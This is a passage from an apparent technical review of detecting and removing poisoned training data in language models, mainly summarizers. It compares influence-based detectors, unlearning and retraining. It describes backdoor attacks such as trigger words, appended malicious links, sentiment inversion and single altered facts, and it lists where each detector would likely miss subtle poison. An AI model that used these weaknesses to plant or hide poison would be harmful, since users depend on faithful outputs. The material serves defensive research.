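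|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 3.9% | 7.7% |
| 3% | 5.9% | 11.5% | 21.6% |
| 5% | 9.8% | 18.5% | 33.7% |
| 10% | 19.0% | 34.4% | 57.0% |

Real checks are unlikely to be fully independent. An accurate summary of a racist attack might fail both the toxicity and bias checks, and such overlap lowers the combined rate. If no clean pair failed more than one check, the combined rate would be $kp$, slightly higher than in the table. For BART-Large, the estimated total is about 18% without overlap, and would fall to about 17% if the four checks made independent mistakes. Each check a defender adds for a new kind of attack raises the total further.

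### Reducing false alarms

Running the checks only on pairs with high influence reduces the number of false alarms. If the checks together flag 17% of clean pairs, checking all 9,000 clean pairs in a set of 10,000 would raise about 1,530 false alarms, while checking the 1,216 clean pairs in the top fifth would raise about 207. This assumes that clean pairs that fail the checks are no more common near the top of the ranking than elsewhere. Results on the New York Times data weakly support this assumption. TracIn, with invented names as its queries, ranked the pairs that broke the name rule barely better than chance, with an auPR of 21.0% against 17.75% for a random ranking. But TracIn is a different method from DataInf and used different queries.

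A defender can also set each threshold on clean data to keep the combined false positive rate low. For a combined rate of 5%, each of four independent checks may flag only about 1.3% of clean pairs. With 1,000 clean pairs for calibration, each threshold would depend on about 13 unusual summaries, so it would be imprecise. It might also miss subtle poison. In a dataset like XSum, a threshold that most honest summaries pass must allow a lot of unsupported content, so a summary with one altered date may well pass too.

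Requiring a pair to fail two checks instead of one is riskier. Suppose each check flags 5% of clean pairs, and a poisoned candidate fails its matching check 89% of the time and each other check 5% of the time. Requiring two failures then lowers the combined false positive rate from 18.5% to 1.4%, but it also lowers the share of poisoned candidates flagged from 91% to 13%. The rule would suit an attack that combines several objectives, but most of the planted attacks had only one.

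Someone could instead read every flagged pair. In the 10,000-pair example, the detector would flag between about 770 and 900 pairs, and reading them at two minutes each would take 26 to 30 hours. Checking factual claims may take longer. Maynez and colleagues let annotators consult Wikipedia and Google Search when judging whether summarizers' unsupported statements were true.

### Where clean validation data comes from

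Thota and Nilizadeh use 1,000 clean documents to compute influence and 500 clean examples to decide when to stop unlearning. They also use clean data to set two of the content thresholds. A defender with that many verified pairs and only 2,000 suspect ones might do better to fine-tune on the verified pairs alone.

Thota and Nilizadeh's alternative, treating pairs with low influence as clean, looks promising at first because the bottom 30% of the ranking contained only about 4% of the poison on average. In a set of 10,000 pairs with 1,000 poisoned, about 38 of the 3,000 lowest-ranked pairs would be poisoned, or 1.3%, compared with 10% of the whole set.

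However, that ranking came from clean queries, which this defender does not have. The defender could start with a method that needs no query set, such as TracIn's measure of each example's influence on its own loss. Thota and Nilizadeh don't test a validation set built this way. This approach would also fail against an attacker who spreads poison evenly across examples of high, medium and low influence, because the bottom third of the ranking would be as poisoned as the rest.

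Pairs with low influence are likely to be typical ones that the model already fits well, so thresholds based on them may be too strict for unpoisoned summaries of unusual documents and cause more false alarms. A validation set without poison can still contain errors. In a random sample of untouched XSum pairs, about three-quarters of the summaries would have unsupported content.

### Removing pairs and retraining

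A defender can test a detector by removing the pairs it flags, retraining the model and measuring the unwanted behaviour again. Ladhak and colleagues did this on the New York Times data. They corrected 20 generated summaries that contained unsupported names, then used CEA and other methods to choose pairs for removal. The table shows the retrained models' results as percentages.

| Method | Pairs removed | Summaries with unsupported names | ROUGE-L |
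|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 18.05 | 44.54 |
| Name rule | 23,000 | 7.14 | 44.94 |
| CEA | 20,000 | 11.90 | 43.82 |
| CEA | 50,000 | 5.24 | 42.51 |
| BM25 | 50,000 | 14.81 | 43.67 |
| BARTScore | 50,000 | 14.27 | 43.11 |
| TracIn | 20,000 | 17.16 | 43.16 |
| TracIn | 50,000 | 17.86 | 41.16 |

Removing 50,000 pairs with CEA reduced the rate of unsupported names by 71%. The rule marked only 23,000 pairs in total as having an unsupported name, so at least 27,000 of the removed pairs had none by that measure. The rule's 23,000 pairs appear to be about 18% of the training set, so 50,000 would be almost 40%. After CEA's removal, ROUGE-L, which scores a summary by the longest sequence of words it shares with the reference, fell by two points. Removing the rule's 23,000 pairs raised ROUGE-L slightly, so the drop probably came from losing useful pairs along with the faulty ones.

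TracIn had the worst results. After it removed 50,000 pairs, the rate of unsupported names barely changed and ROUGE-L fell by 3.4 points. It may have selected many pairs that the model needed. Without a test that removes 50,000 pairs at random, it is unclear how much of each drop comes from having less data.

CEA ranked ordinary errors much less accurately than planted ones, with an auPR of 44.7% on the New York Times data compared with a mean of 93% in the name-swap tests. This is partly because the labels contain mistakes. spaCy did not recognize Joanne Starkey or the music critic Jon Pareles as people, so ranking their reviews highly lowered CEA's score. The model could also keep learning from names that spaCy missed, which may explain why 7% of summaries still had unsupported names after the rule-based removal.

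Removal also suppressed some correct names. The original model correctly credited a baseball column to George Vecsey, but the model retrained with CEA wrote only "Article discusses". The measure counts this change as an improvement if the name is missing from the article, even though the earlier summary was more informative.

Removing examples from E2E did no visible harm. Ladhak and colleagues used five corrected descriptions and removed as many pairs as the handwritten rules did, which seems to be about half the training set. The rate of semantic errors fell from 6.08% to 2.76% with CEA, 5.08% with TracIn and 1.43% with the rules. ROUGE-L rose slightly in all three cases. E2E descriptions cover a narrow range of restaurant facts, so the remaining pairs could presumably still teach the task. A few thousand news summaries are less likely to overlap that much.

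Removing the wrong end of an influence ranking can reduce a model's accuracy nearly to chance. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, trained a reward model, which predicts which of two summaries people prefer, on about 8,500 comparisons from the TL;DR dataset. Removing the 10% with the most harmful influence scores raised accuracy by 1.5%, which was not statistically significant with 1,000 test comparisons. Removing the 30% that seemed most helpful lowered accuracy to about 56%, where guessing gives 50%. When they used plain gradient similarity to choose the most helpful 30%, accuracy fell to chance.

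The model had only a billion parameters, and the researchers discarded the original posts, so its input was only the summaries. The asymmetry is still a reason for caution with detectors that rank by absolute influence, because their candidate sets can include the most helpful pairs. Only the content checks in Thota and Nilizadeh's detector keep it from removing those pairs.

### Gradient-ascent unlearning compared with retraining

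Retraining leaves out the flagged pairs and fine-tunes the original model again. Gradient-ascent unlearning starts from the poisoned model and reverses the usual training step:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha \sum_{z \in B_t} \nabla \ell(z, \theta_t).$$

Here $B_t$ is a small batch of flagged pairs and $\alpha$ is the step size. Each step raises the model's loss on the flagged pairs, so the model becomes less likely to produce their summaries. Thota and Nilizadeh use batches of 16 and at most 50 steps. Every ten steps they measure ROUGE-1 on clean data and restore the last saved copy of the model if the score has fallen below 95% of its original value.

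This method was compared with retraining and four other remedies, with 10% of the data poisoned. SISA trains separate models on ten parts of the data and retrains only the affected models. Selective pruning deletes the neurons that respond most strongly to the flagged pairs. Adversarial training limits how much any one example can affect the model. Recovery is supposed to measure how often the model stops showing the planted behaviour.

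| Remedy | Recovery | Change in ROUGE-1 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 100% | 0.000 | 18 |
| Gradient ascent, pairs chosen with DataInf | 85.3% | −0.004 | 14 |
| SISA | 76.1% | −0.010 | 22 |
| Selective pruning | 70.0% | −0.017 | 8 |
| Gradient ascent, pairs chosen with TracIn | 68.0% | −0.012 | 35 |
| Adversarial training | 59.0% | −0.013 | 25 |

The paper claims that the defence needs four to six times less computation than full retraining, but the times for the smaller models do not support this. Computing influence takes 14 minutes, which brings the total to 28 minutes with unlearning and 32 with retraining. Unlearning therefore saves four minutes, but its recovery rate is almost 15 points lower.

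Unlearning could save more time on the bigger language models, where computing influence takes about three hours, each round of unlearning about eight minutes, and retraining several hours. If retraining takes three hours, unlearning alone is more than 20 times faster, but detection plus unlearning is only about twice as fast as detection plus retraining. A defender can reuse the influence scores whether unlearning several times or retraining several times with different cutoffs.

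The perfect score for retraining is hard to interpret. Thota and Nilizadeh describe this baseline as removing the detected pairs, but their detector misses some of the poison, and even a clean summarizer makes factual errors. They may have removed all the planted pairs instead, or treated the retrained model as the standard for full recovery. If retraining had a complete list of the poison and gradient ascent did not, the 15-point gap between the two methods reflects missed pairs as well as imperfect unlearning. Thota and Nilizadeh also measure recovery with some of the classifiers they use for detection, so a classifier that misses poison during detection may miss it again when they measure recovery.

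The figure for gradient ascent is uncertain too. The tests against attackers who know the detector give a recovery rate of 90.5% for the standard attack at the same poison share. The paper describes the unlearning step size as a tenth of the fine-tuning rate, but the rates it lists differ by only a factor of two. Its method section estimates that unlearning takes 30 to 40 minutes, not 14.

### Why unlearning a clean example costs more

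If retraining leaves out a clean pair, the model can often learn the same thing from similar pairs. Gradient ascent on that pair instead trains the model not to produce the pair's summary.

In the mean-fitting example, 1,800 clean values of $+1$ and 200 poisoned values of $-1$ give a fitted mean of 0.8 instead of 1. The defender flags 200 values and either refits the mean without them or takes 50 gradient-ascent steps on their average loss, with a step size of 0.01. Each step increases the distance between the mean and the flagged values by 1%, so 50 steps increase it by 64%.

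| Flagged values | Mean after refitting without them | Mean after gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| The 200 poisoned values | 1.00 | 1.96 |
| 200 clean values, by mistake | 0.78 | 0.67 |

Flagging clean values by mistake lowers the mean by about 0.02 with refitting and 0.13 with gradient ascent. The exact ratio depends on the step size and the number of steps, but gradient ascent, unlike refitting, has no natural end point. Even when the defender flags exactly the right values, ascent passes the correct mean after about 11 steps and keeps going.

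In a language model, the loss on a summary can also grow without limit. Stopping at a 5% drop in ROUGE-1 should keep the summaries coherent, but ROUGE is poor at catching factual errors. ROUGE-1 fell by only 0.004 on average, probably in part because about nine out of ten flagged pairs were poisoned. With a less precise detector, the model would unlearn more clean pairs, and the paper does not test how much more damage that would do.

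Even a correctly flagged pair contains clean text. If a factual distortion changes one word in a 100-word summary, gradient ascent also makes the 99 correct words less likely. The altered word should contribute a larger gradient than the others if the model assigns it a low probability, but the difference should be smaller if the model has memorized the summary. Dropping the pair and retraining avoids this problem.

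### When unlearning or retraining leaves the attack in place

Studies of other models give reasons to be cautious about using unlearning to remove poison. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods using a complete list of the poisoned examples. None of the methods could undo all the attacks on image classifiers and language models. In the language test, the poison made a model give a chosen sentiment label to texts containing a trigger word such as "Disney". The researchers concluded that unlearning offers "limited benefit over retraining" at present.

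A high loss on the flagged examples does not prove that unlearning worked. A model that was not trained on a clean example will usually still predict it well, because similar examples teach the same thing. Similarly, a summarizer that was not trained on a summary with one altered date should still assign high probability to most of its words. If unlearning pushes the loss far above that level, it has trained the model to avoid the flagged summaries.

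Pawelczyk and colleagues propose a more direct test. Before training, the researcher adds known random noise $\xi$ to some of the inputs. After unlearning those examples, the researcher computes

$$I = \frac{g \cdot \xi}{\varepsilon \lVert g \rVert},$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the clean input and $\varepsilon$ is the standard deviation of the noise. If the model retains no trace of the noise, these values average about zero. A positive average shows that unlearning was incomplete. The test takes only one training run, but the noise has to be in the data beforehand, so it is more useful for comparing unlearning methods than for checking a summarizer that is already poisoned.

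*MUBox* (2025), a framework for evaluating unlearning, found that unlearning results on image classifiers varied with the type and setting of the attack, even when the defender knew which images were poisoned. One method, PGU, failed to maintain the classifier's accuracy when the number of mislabelled images to unlearn rose from 2,500 to 5,000.

A different weakness of retraining is that any poison the detector missed goes back into the model. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, altered 1% of the training data for image classifiers and then revealed part of the altered set to the defender. Retraining failed to remove the harmful effects even when the defender knew 80% of the altered set. Selective Synaptic Dampening, which weakens the parameters most important to the known bad examples, removed a backdoor when the defender knew only 10%. But it greatly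 reduced overall accuracy and failed completely when the altered data swapped labels between two classes, such as cats and dogs. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, later modified the method for backdoors and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

Goel and colleagues revealed a random sample of the altered data, while Thota and Nilizadeh's detector tends to find the most influential poisoned examples. If influence is a good guide to harm, the roughly 30% of poisoned examples that the detector probably misses should do less damage than a random 30% would.

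## Detection experiments on other text generators

Researchers have tested poison detectors on models that translate, answer questions, follow instructions, chat and complete code. Some detectors find nearly all the poison with no false alarms. However, most of the attacks tested pair a trigger with the same malicious output every time, and the most accurate detectors rely on that repetition. Summaries follow the wording of their documents, and an attacker can change a different fact in each summary without using a trigger. None of these experiments involved summarization, so all statements in this section about how a signal would work on summaries are inferences.

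### Answers that repeat the same text

*Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes RFTC (Reference-Filtration and Tfidf-Clustering). RFTC examines the training answers before fine-tuning, so it does not need the fine-tuned model.

In the first stage, a small reference model trained on the same task with other data generates an answer to each training input. The defender then splits the training answer into sentences and computes the percentage of each sentence's two-word sequences that also appear in the reference answer. If any sentence scores below 10%, the defender treats the example as suspicious. An insult at the end of a translation scores low because it shares almost nothing with the reference translation, so this method can detect it even if the rest of the translation is correct.

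RFTC's second stage uses TF-IDF to turn each suspicious answer into a list of word weights, which are higher for words that are rare in the dataset. The k-means algorithm then groups similar answers into clusters. Poisoned answers that contain the same sentence should form tight clusters, while clean answers vary more. RFTC treats the loosest cluster as clean and flags all the others.

Chen and colleagues tested RFTC on two English-to-Chinese translation datasets and on CoQA, a question-answering dataset, with Llama 2 7B as the model under attack. The poisoned answers ended with an unrelated sentence, such as "But this is a wrong answer." The triggers were rare words, pairs of interjections such as "well" and "oh", or an unusual sentence structure. RFTC had a recall of 96% to nearly 100% and a false positive rate of 0.0% in every case. Filtering reduced the attacks' success rate from 80–99%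 to zero.

Clustering without the first stage was much less reliable. The table gives results, as percentages, for 10,000 translation examples. RFTC's false positive rate was zero throughout.

| Trigger | Injection rate | Total poison share | Recall, clustering alone | False positive rate, clustering alone | Recall, RFTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 5 | 15 | 97.8 | 0.0 | 97.4 |
| Rare word | 2 | 6 | 65.9 | 0.0 | 97.8 |
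| Rare word | 1 | 3 | 99.7 | 23.2 | 65.4 |
| Interjections | 5 | 15 | 97.8 | 0.0 | 97.3 |
| Interjections | 2 | 6 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 98.7 |
| Interjections | 1 | 3 | 67.8 | 23.5 | 98.7 |
| Sentence structure | 5 | 5 | 98.8 | 0.0 | 98.4 |
| Sentence structure | 2 | 2 | 98.5 | 0.0 | 98.5 |
| Sentence structure | 1 | 1 | 99.0 | 43.8 | 99.0 |

The injection rate seems to apply to each malicious sentence separately. The first two attacks each used three such sentences, and the published F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, are consistent with a total share of poisoned examples three times the injection rate.

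Clustering alone raises more false alarms at 1% because a small group of poisoned answers no longer justifies a cluster of its own. K-means places its clusters so as to reduce the total squared distance between the answers and their cluster centres. Suppose a fraction $p$ of $N$ answers is poisoned, and the poisoned answers' centre lies at a distance $\delta$ from the clean answers' centre. Giving the poisoned answers their own cluster reduces the total by $Np(1-p)\delta^2$. Dividing the clean answers into two equal topics whose centres are $\gamma$ apart reduces it by about $N(1-p)\gamma^2/4$. The poison gets its own cluster first only if

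$$p > \frac{\gamma^2}{4\delta^2}.$$

If $\delta$ is three times $\gamma$, the threshold is about 2.8%. When the poisoned share is below that, the algorithm separates two clean topics, and the detector flags the tighter one as poison. RFTC allows up to ten clusters, so its threshold will differ, but it can still split clean topics rather than isolate the poison. With the sentence-structure trigger at 1%, clustering alone flagged 43.8% of the clean examples, so its precision was about 2%.

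The first stage removes about 85% of the clean examples and keeps nearly all the poisoned ones, which raises a poison share of 1% to about 6% and a share of 3% to about 17%. Several of the low recall figures are close to one third or two thirds, which suggests that clustering found one or two of the three malicious sentences and missed the others completely. RFTC's 65.4% may have the same cause.

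RFTC also raises false alarms on unpoisoned data, since k-means divides clean answers into clusters too. It flagged 4.7% of one clean translation dataset, 0.04% of the other and 9.4% of clean CoQA. A defender who does not know whether an attack took place should expect similar false alarm rates.

RFTC would probably be bad at detecting subtle poison in summaries. Suppose the reference model writes "The council rejected the plan to close the library." The correct summary "Councillors voted to keep the library open" shares only one of its six two-word sequences with that sentence and scores 17. A poisoned summary that replaces "rejected" with "approved" shares six of its eight and scores 75, so the false summary looks much less suspicious than the true one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that comparing open-ended answers is still difficult.

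The clustering stage could find an advertisement or link that an attacker adds to hundreds of summaries, but unrelated wrong dates share no text for it to group. The stage might also flag honest summaries that follow a formula, such as the *New York Times* summaries that begin with a critic's name and "reviews".

### Gradients that form a cluster

Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, look for repetition in the gradients instead of the text. Their method, GraCeFul, also runs before fine-tuning and needs the training data and the base model's parameters.

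For each training example, GraCeFul computes the gradient of the model's output layer. This layer is a matrix $W$ that turns the model's internal state $h_t$ at each position into a score for every word in the vocabulary. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_W \ell = \sum_t (p_t - e_{s_t})\,h_t^\top,$$

where $p_t$ lists the model's predicted probabilities and $e_{s_t}$ is 1 for the word that actually comes next and 0 for all others. A word that the model predicts badly contributes a large term. If every poisoned answer ends with the same unexpected sentence, similar large terms appear in all the poisoned gradients.

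In Llama 2 7B, this gradient has about 131 million entries per example. GraCeFul applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the gradient as a sum of waves, and keeps the lowest-frequency 1/64 of the result. It compresses that part to 32 numbers per example, sorts the examples into two clusters and discards the smaller cluster.

It is unclear how much the cosine transform contributes. Wu, Cheng and colleagues chose it because earlier work found that models learn planted behaviour faster at low frequencies. But the frequencies here depend on the order of the words in the vocabulary, which is largely arbitrary. The main ablations vary the layer and the clustering algorithm but do not compare the transform with plain gradients. All three clustering algorithms worked. The attacks still succeeded 60% to 99% of the time when a layer near the model's input was used instead of one near its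 output.

The experiments used four question-answering datasets in which 10% of the examples were poisoned. Every poisoned answer was correct but ended with an invitation to click a malicious link. GraCeFul's recall was 87% to 89% on one dataset and at least 98% on the other three, and its F1 scores imply a precision of almost exactly 100%. An older method, CUBE, clusters the internal states of a model that has been fine-tuned on the suspect data. It found all the poisoned examples, but its F1 scores imply a precision of only 14% to 54%. GraCeFul took 40 minutes to filter one dataset, and CUBE took 114.

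Chen and colleagues got weaker results when they tested GraCeFul as a rival to RFTC.

| Test of GraCeFul | Malicious sentences | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, question answering | One | 87–100% | About 0% |
| Retest, translation | One | 98–99% | 4% |
| Retest, translation | Three | 34–100% | 2–4% |
| Retest, CoQA | One | 100% | 17% |
| Retest, CoQA | Three | 67–100% | 20–21% |

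Their explanation is that GraCeFul assumes a single trigger. This fits the recall figures, because two clusters cannot separate three kinds of poison from each other and from clean data. It does not explain why the false positive rate on CoQA was 17% with only one malicious sentence, when the original experiments found almost no false alarms there. The retest used a lower poison share, about 5% to 6%, and its set-up may also have differed.

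Because GraCeFul always discards the smaller of two clusters, it removes clean examples from any dataset that has no poison. If a summarization dataset contains many news articles and fewer scientific papers, the clusters might split by subject, and GraCeFul would discard the scientific papers. Factual distortion would also be hard to detect this way. An example's gradient is a sum of terms, one for each word in the summary. If a 100-word summary has one false date, only one term directly reflects the change, and the word it corresponds to differs from one poisoned pair to the next.

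### Influence that survives a change of sentiment

*Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function* (Li, 2025) computes influence scores with EK-FAC, which requires the fine-tuned model as well as the data. Its method looks for training examples whose influence stays the same when the query changes, whereas Δ-Influence looks for those whose influence collapses.

The detector flags training examples whose influence on a test sentence is strong and stays the same when the sentence's sentiment is reversed, for example from positive to negative. An ordinary example that helped the model label the original sentence should push the model towards the wrong label after the change, so its influence should change sign. A poisoned example that teaches the model to answer "positive" whenever a trigger appears should push the model the same way before and after.

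The main test used 50,000 examples from ten instruction-following tasks. Li poisoned 1,000 of them (2%) by replacing people's names with "James Bond" and changing the labels to positive, then fine-tuned T5-small. The transformation put "Sorry, NOT" before each test input and "!!!" after it. The method flagged 653 examples, but only 23 of them were poisoned (3.5% precision, 2.3% recall and a 1.3% false positive rate). A random selection of 653 examples would contain about 13 poisoned ones.

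Even this modest result depended on a list of the trigger words, which a defender would not have. Li computed influence on the 100 test inputs with the most trigger words, although the paper presents the method as needing no prior knowledge of the attack. Ranking training examples by their own loss did worse, with no poisoned examples among the top 1,000.

The attack was also weak. Over 32 test tasks, the poisoned model gave positive answers 64% of the time, compared with 62% for a model trained on clean data. Accuracy on selected tasks was 56.5% before fine-tuning, and it was the same after clean fine-tuning, after poisoned fine-tuning, and after the flagged examples were removed. An influence method has little effect to measure if most of the poisoned examples hardly affect the model.

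A second version combines six transformations, including paraphrases and substituted antonyms. It was tested on 1,000 sentiment examples, 3.3% of which were poisoned. Flagging only the examples that several kinds of transformation marked as suspicious gave a recall of 91% with no false alarms. Flagging the examples whose influence varied most gave a recall of 100% and a precision of 66%. This second rule is hard to reconcile with the original idea that the influence of poison should stay the same. Both results are based on about 33 poisoned examples, and computing the scores took up to four hours.

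Results on other models were weaker. Li poisoned 1% of a set of school maths problems so that a small coding model would answer "James Bond always wins." Six of the ten highest-ranked examples were poisoned, but only 15 of the top 100 were. Removing those 100 examples completely stopped the model from producing the phrase, even though about 60 poisoned examples probably remained. In work on images, Li, Li and colleagues also stopped one attack by removing a small part of the poison.

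On TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, a simpler influence threshold had a recall of 100% and a precision of 5.9% when 5% of the data was poisoned. This implies it flagged about 85% of the data, which is barely better than flagging everything.

For summarizers, this signal best suits an attack in which a trigger always adds the same spin. In trigger-free sentiment inversion, the poisoned summaries are negative for positive documents and positive for negative ones, so changing a document's sentiment should also change the sign of these pairs' influence, much as it does for clean pairs. A false date does not depend on sentiment, so the transformation gives no reason to expect a difference.

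### Tracing back from unsafe outputs

Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, present DABUF, a method that ranks training examples by the cosine similarity between their gradients and the gradient of a set of target texts. DABUF needs the fine-tuned model's parameters. The researchers found that a model's bad outputs work poorly as target texts when the outputs are long.

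The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on about 41,700 harmless conversations with unsafe ones mixed in. One training set had 97 unsafe conversations from ToxicChat, and the other had 65 from XSTest-Response. The paper reports that unsafe conversations made up less than 0.025% of the data, but these counts give 0.23% and 0.16%. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve (auPR) as a percentage, and both attribution rankings are for the fine-tuned Llama 3.

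| Ranking | ToxicChat | XSTest-Response |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Attribution from the model's unsafe responses | 4.7 | 35.4 |
| Attribution from verified unsafe training examples | 52.0 | 74.1 |
| Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier | 30.3 | 82.5 |
| WildGuard, a safety classifier | 44.5 | 85.9 |

Attribution from whole responses still did about 20 times better than chance on ToxicChat, but only 14 of the 100 highest-ranked examples were unsafe. Gemma 2 showed the same pattern. Pan and colleagues attribute this to ordinary words, which make up most of even a harmful answer. When they used the gradient of a single word as the target on XSTest-Response, auPR was 4% to 7% for "and", "the" and "on", compared with 13% to 27% for "poison", "weapon" and "commit".

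To get better targets, the researchers ran a safety classifier over the training data and had people check the fewer than 200 candidates it found. They used the verified unsafe examples as targets, 30 of them for ToxicChat. This raised the number of unsafe examples in the top 100 to 51. But the targets came from the same training data that DABUF then ranked, and the paper does not specify whether the researchers removed them first. If they did not, up to 30 of the 51 were targets that people had already identified as unsafe.

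This step was unnecessary for short outputs. In a test of gender bias, Pan and colleagues added 150 biographies of female physicians with the occupation changed to "nurse" to 10,000 ordinary biographies, so 1.5% of the examples were poisoned. They used 50 biased predictions as targets. The auPR was 47% with Llama 3 and 53% with Gemma 2. With Llama 3, 61 of the top 100 examples were poisoned, for a recall of 41% and a false positive rate of 0.4%.

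Removing those 100 examples and retraining did not reliably remove the bias. The researchers measured how much more often a model recognized male physicians than female ones. With Llama 3, the gap fell only from 16 to 14 percentage points, while a model trained without the poison had a gap of 4 points. With Gemma 2, it fell from 8 points to 2, the same gap as without the poison.

These biographies are the closest counterpart in this section to representational bias in summaries, but the model's answer was only one occupation. A summary's gradient comes from perhaps 100 words, and "emotional" may be the only biased one. Unsafe summaries should therefore be noisier queries than these predictions, unless the defender subtracts the gradient of a corrected summary to cancel the words they share, as CEA does. Using verified poisoned training examples as targets would avoid that correction, but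 the defender would first have to find some of them by checking content.

### Scoring individual words

In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) also found that standard influence scores locate toxic data poorly. They trained a small language model, Pythia-160M, on a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, then used EK-FAC to rank the training examples by influence on a set of toxic sentences. Removing up to 10% of the examples, highest-ranked first, and retraining reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33%, but also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

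Unlike a poisoning test, this experiment used toxicity that occurred naturally in web text, so there was no list of poisoned examples against which to compute precision or recall. The model was also trained from scratch on this data, whereas a summarizer is fine-tuned from a pretrained model. The result is evidence against using influence alone to clean up toxic data, but it is only weak evidence about how well influence would find a few hundred planted summaries.

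IF-Guide makes two changes to the score. It subtracts each training example's influence on non-toxic sentences from its influence on toxic ones, which reduces the effect of common words. It also scores each token separately instead of scoring the whole text. It then selects high-scoring tokens, giving priority to documents that contain many of them, and adds one neighbouring token on each side. The selection stops at 2% of all tokens.

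During training, IF-Guide penalizes the model for producing the selected tokens, and the model learns from the rest of the text as usual. Coalson and colleagues scored the most toxic of 25 continuations of each prompt on a scale from 0 to 1. For Pythia-160M, IF-Guide lowered the average score from 0.56 to 0.10. Using a toxicity classifier to replace toxic training examples with clean ones lowered it only to 0.34. This comparison does not show that IF-Guide finds toxic text more accurately, because IF-Guide penalizes toxic text while the classifier baseline only leaves it out.

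Scoring individual words could help find factual distortion in summaries, because the score of a single false date would not be averaged with those of 99 correct words. The penalty might also leave the correct words in a poisoned summary alone, whereas gradient-ascent unlearning affects them too. The defender would still need examples of the error as queries. IF-Guide used up to 10,000 toxic examples, and collecting that many false dates would be hard.

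The access requirements are less strict than for most influence methods. Scores from a model with up to 7.5 times fewer parameters worked about as well as scores from the target model. Scoring a billion tokens took 145 hours with a billion-parameter model and 7.5 hours with Pythia-160M and faster arithmetic. A defender might be able to fine-tune a small summarizer on the suspect pairs and use its scores to search for poison that affects a larger one.

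### Tracing one reported incident

*Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes CodeTracer, which starts from one malicious code completion that a user has reported. It needs the report and the fine-tuning data, but not the model's gradients or parameters.

1. An external language model reads the prompt and the completion and writes a "fingerprint", a structured description of the unsafe behaviour that ignores details such as variable names.
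2. A code encoder, which turns code into a list of numbers that reflects its function, compares the malicious snippet with every function in the training files. Each file gets the score of its best match, and only the highest-scoring files go to the next step.
3. The language model reads each remaining file and decides whether it contains the same unsafe behaviour as the fingerprint.

Scoring a file by its best-matching function avoids the dilution that Pan and colleagues found in long responses, since the rest of the file no longer lowers the score when only a short passage is malicious.

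Gao and colleagues fine-tuned CodeGen, a family of code completion models, on 80,000 clean Python files plus a small number of poisoned ones. Most attacks added 20 poisoned files, or 0.025% of the data, and one added 140, or 0.17%. They tested ten attacks and three kinds of security flaw, and compared CodeTracer with sixteen other methods. They report that CodeTracer was consistently accurate and made few false identifications.

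Accuracy is a poor measure when so few files are poisoned, and even a false positive rate of 0.1% would produce 80 false alarms for 20 poisoned files. CodeTracer limits this problem by sending only a small set of files to the language model.

The method's final step tests whether a file contains the same flaw as the reported completion. Honest programmers also write insecure code, so a match does not prove that the file was planted or that it caused the completion. The method also assumes that users report honestly, and a false report could direct the search towards legitimate files.

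A version for summaries could start from a reported false statement, retrieve training pairs with similar sentences and ask a language model whether each summary makes the same error. This should work for a repeated error, such as "China" in place of "England", or for insults aimed at one group. If the error is an isolated wrong date, the search has no repeated error to match, and retrieval would probably find summaries on the same topic instead of summaries with the same kind of error. The defender could search more broadly for any date that contradicts the document, but the final step would then be an ordinary factual consistency check.

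### Influence compared with simpler signals

The DATE-LM benchmark tests attribution methods on three tasks: choosing useful training data, filtering toxic or biased data, and finding the source of facts. Jiao and colleagues found that no method was best on all three.

The experiments on chat data also gave mixed results. In the gender-bias test with Llama 3, DABUF reached an auPR of 47%, against 9% for a ranking by text similarity. Removing the examples chosen by text similarity widened Llama 3's gender gap from 16 to 28 points. On XSTest-Response, where the harm is explicit, both safety classifiers did better than DABUF. A likely reason is that an explicit threat is easy to recognize from the text alone, while a physician's biography labelled "nurse" reads like any other biography.

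By the same logic, influence should add least for toxic summaries and most for changes that look ordinary. Thota and Nilizadeh's results fit only the first prediction. Their content checks were most precise on toxic summaries, but influence ranked representational bias lower than any other objective.

The last column of the table below lists the most likely failure on summaries, which none of these studies tested.

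| Signal | Access needed | Assumption | Likely failure on summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated text in answers (RFTC) | Data and a small reference model | Poisoned answers share a sentence that the reference model would not write | A one-word edit passes the filter and forms no cluster |
| Clustered gradients (GraCeFul) | Data and the base model's parameters | Poison forms one cluster, smaller than the clean one | The clusters separate subjects or styles |
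| Influence unchanged by sentiment (Li) | Data and the fine-tuned model's parameters | A trigger pushes the output one way whatever the input says | Trigger-free inversion changes with the document, as clean pairs do |
| Attribution from unsafe outputs (DABUF) | Data, the fine-tuned model's parameters and unsafe examples | Poison shares a gradient direction with the unsafe examples | Correct words hide the altered one |
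| Influence of single words (IF-Guide) | Data, many bad examples and a model trained on the data, which may be smaller | The same kinds of words cause the harm each time | Each false name or date is a different word |
| Match with a reported incident (CodeTracer) | Data, an external language model and one honest report | Poisoned examples share the reported behaviour | The search finds the same topic instead of the same error |

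## How far tests with planted poison can be trusted

Researchers who test a detector by planting poison choose which pairs to alter, how many and for what purpose. Thota and Nilizadeh's main detection results come from tests in which 10% of the pairs were poisoned, those pairs probably had high influence before they were altered, and there was a content check for every objective. An attack that differs in any of these ways could be much harder to find.

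### Poison planted where the detector looks

The 2024 attack and, it seems, the 2026 attack altered high-influence pairs, which is also where the detector looks. A poisoned pair can therefore rank high because it was already influential or because the alteration made it so. The influence formula separates the two. For an original pair $z$, its altered version $z'$ and a query $q$, all scored in the same model,

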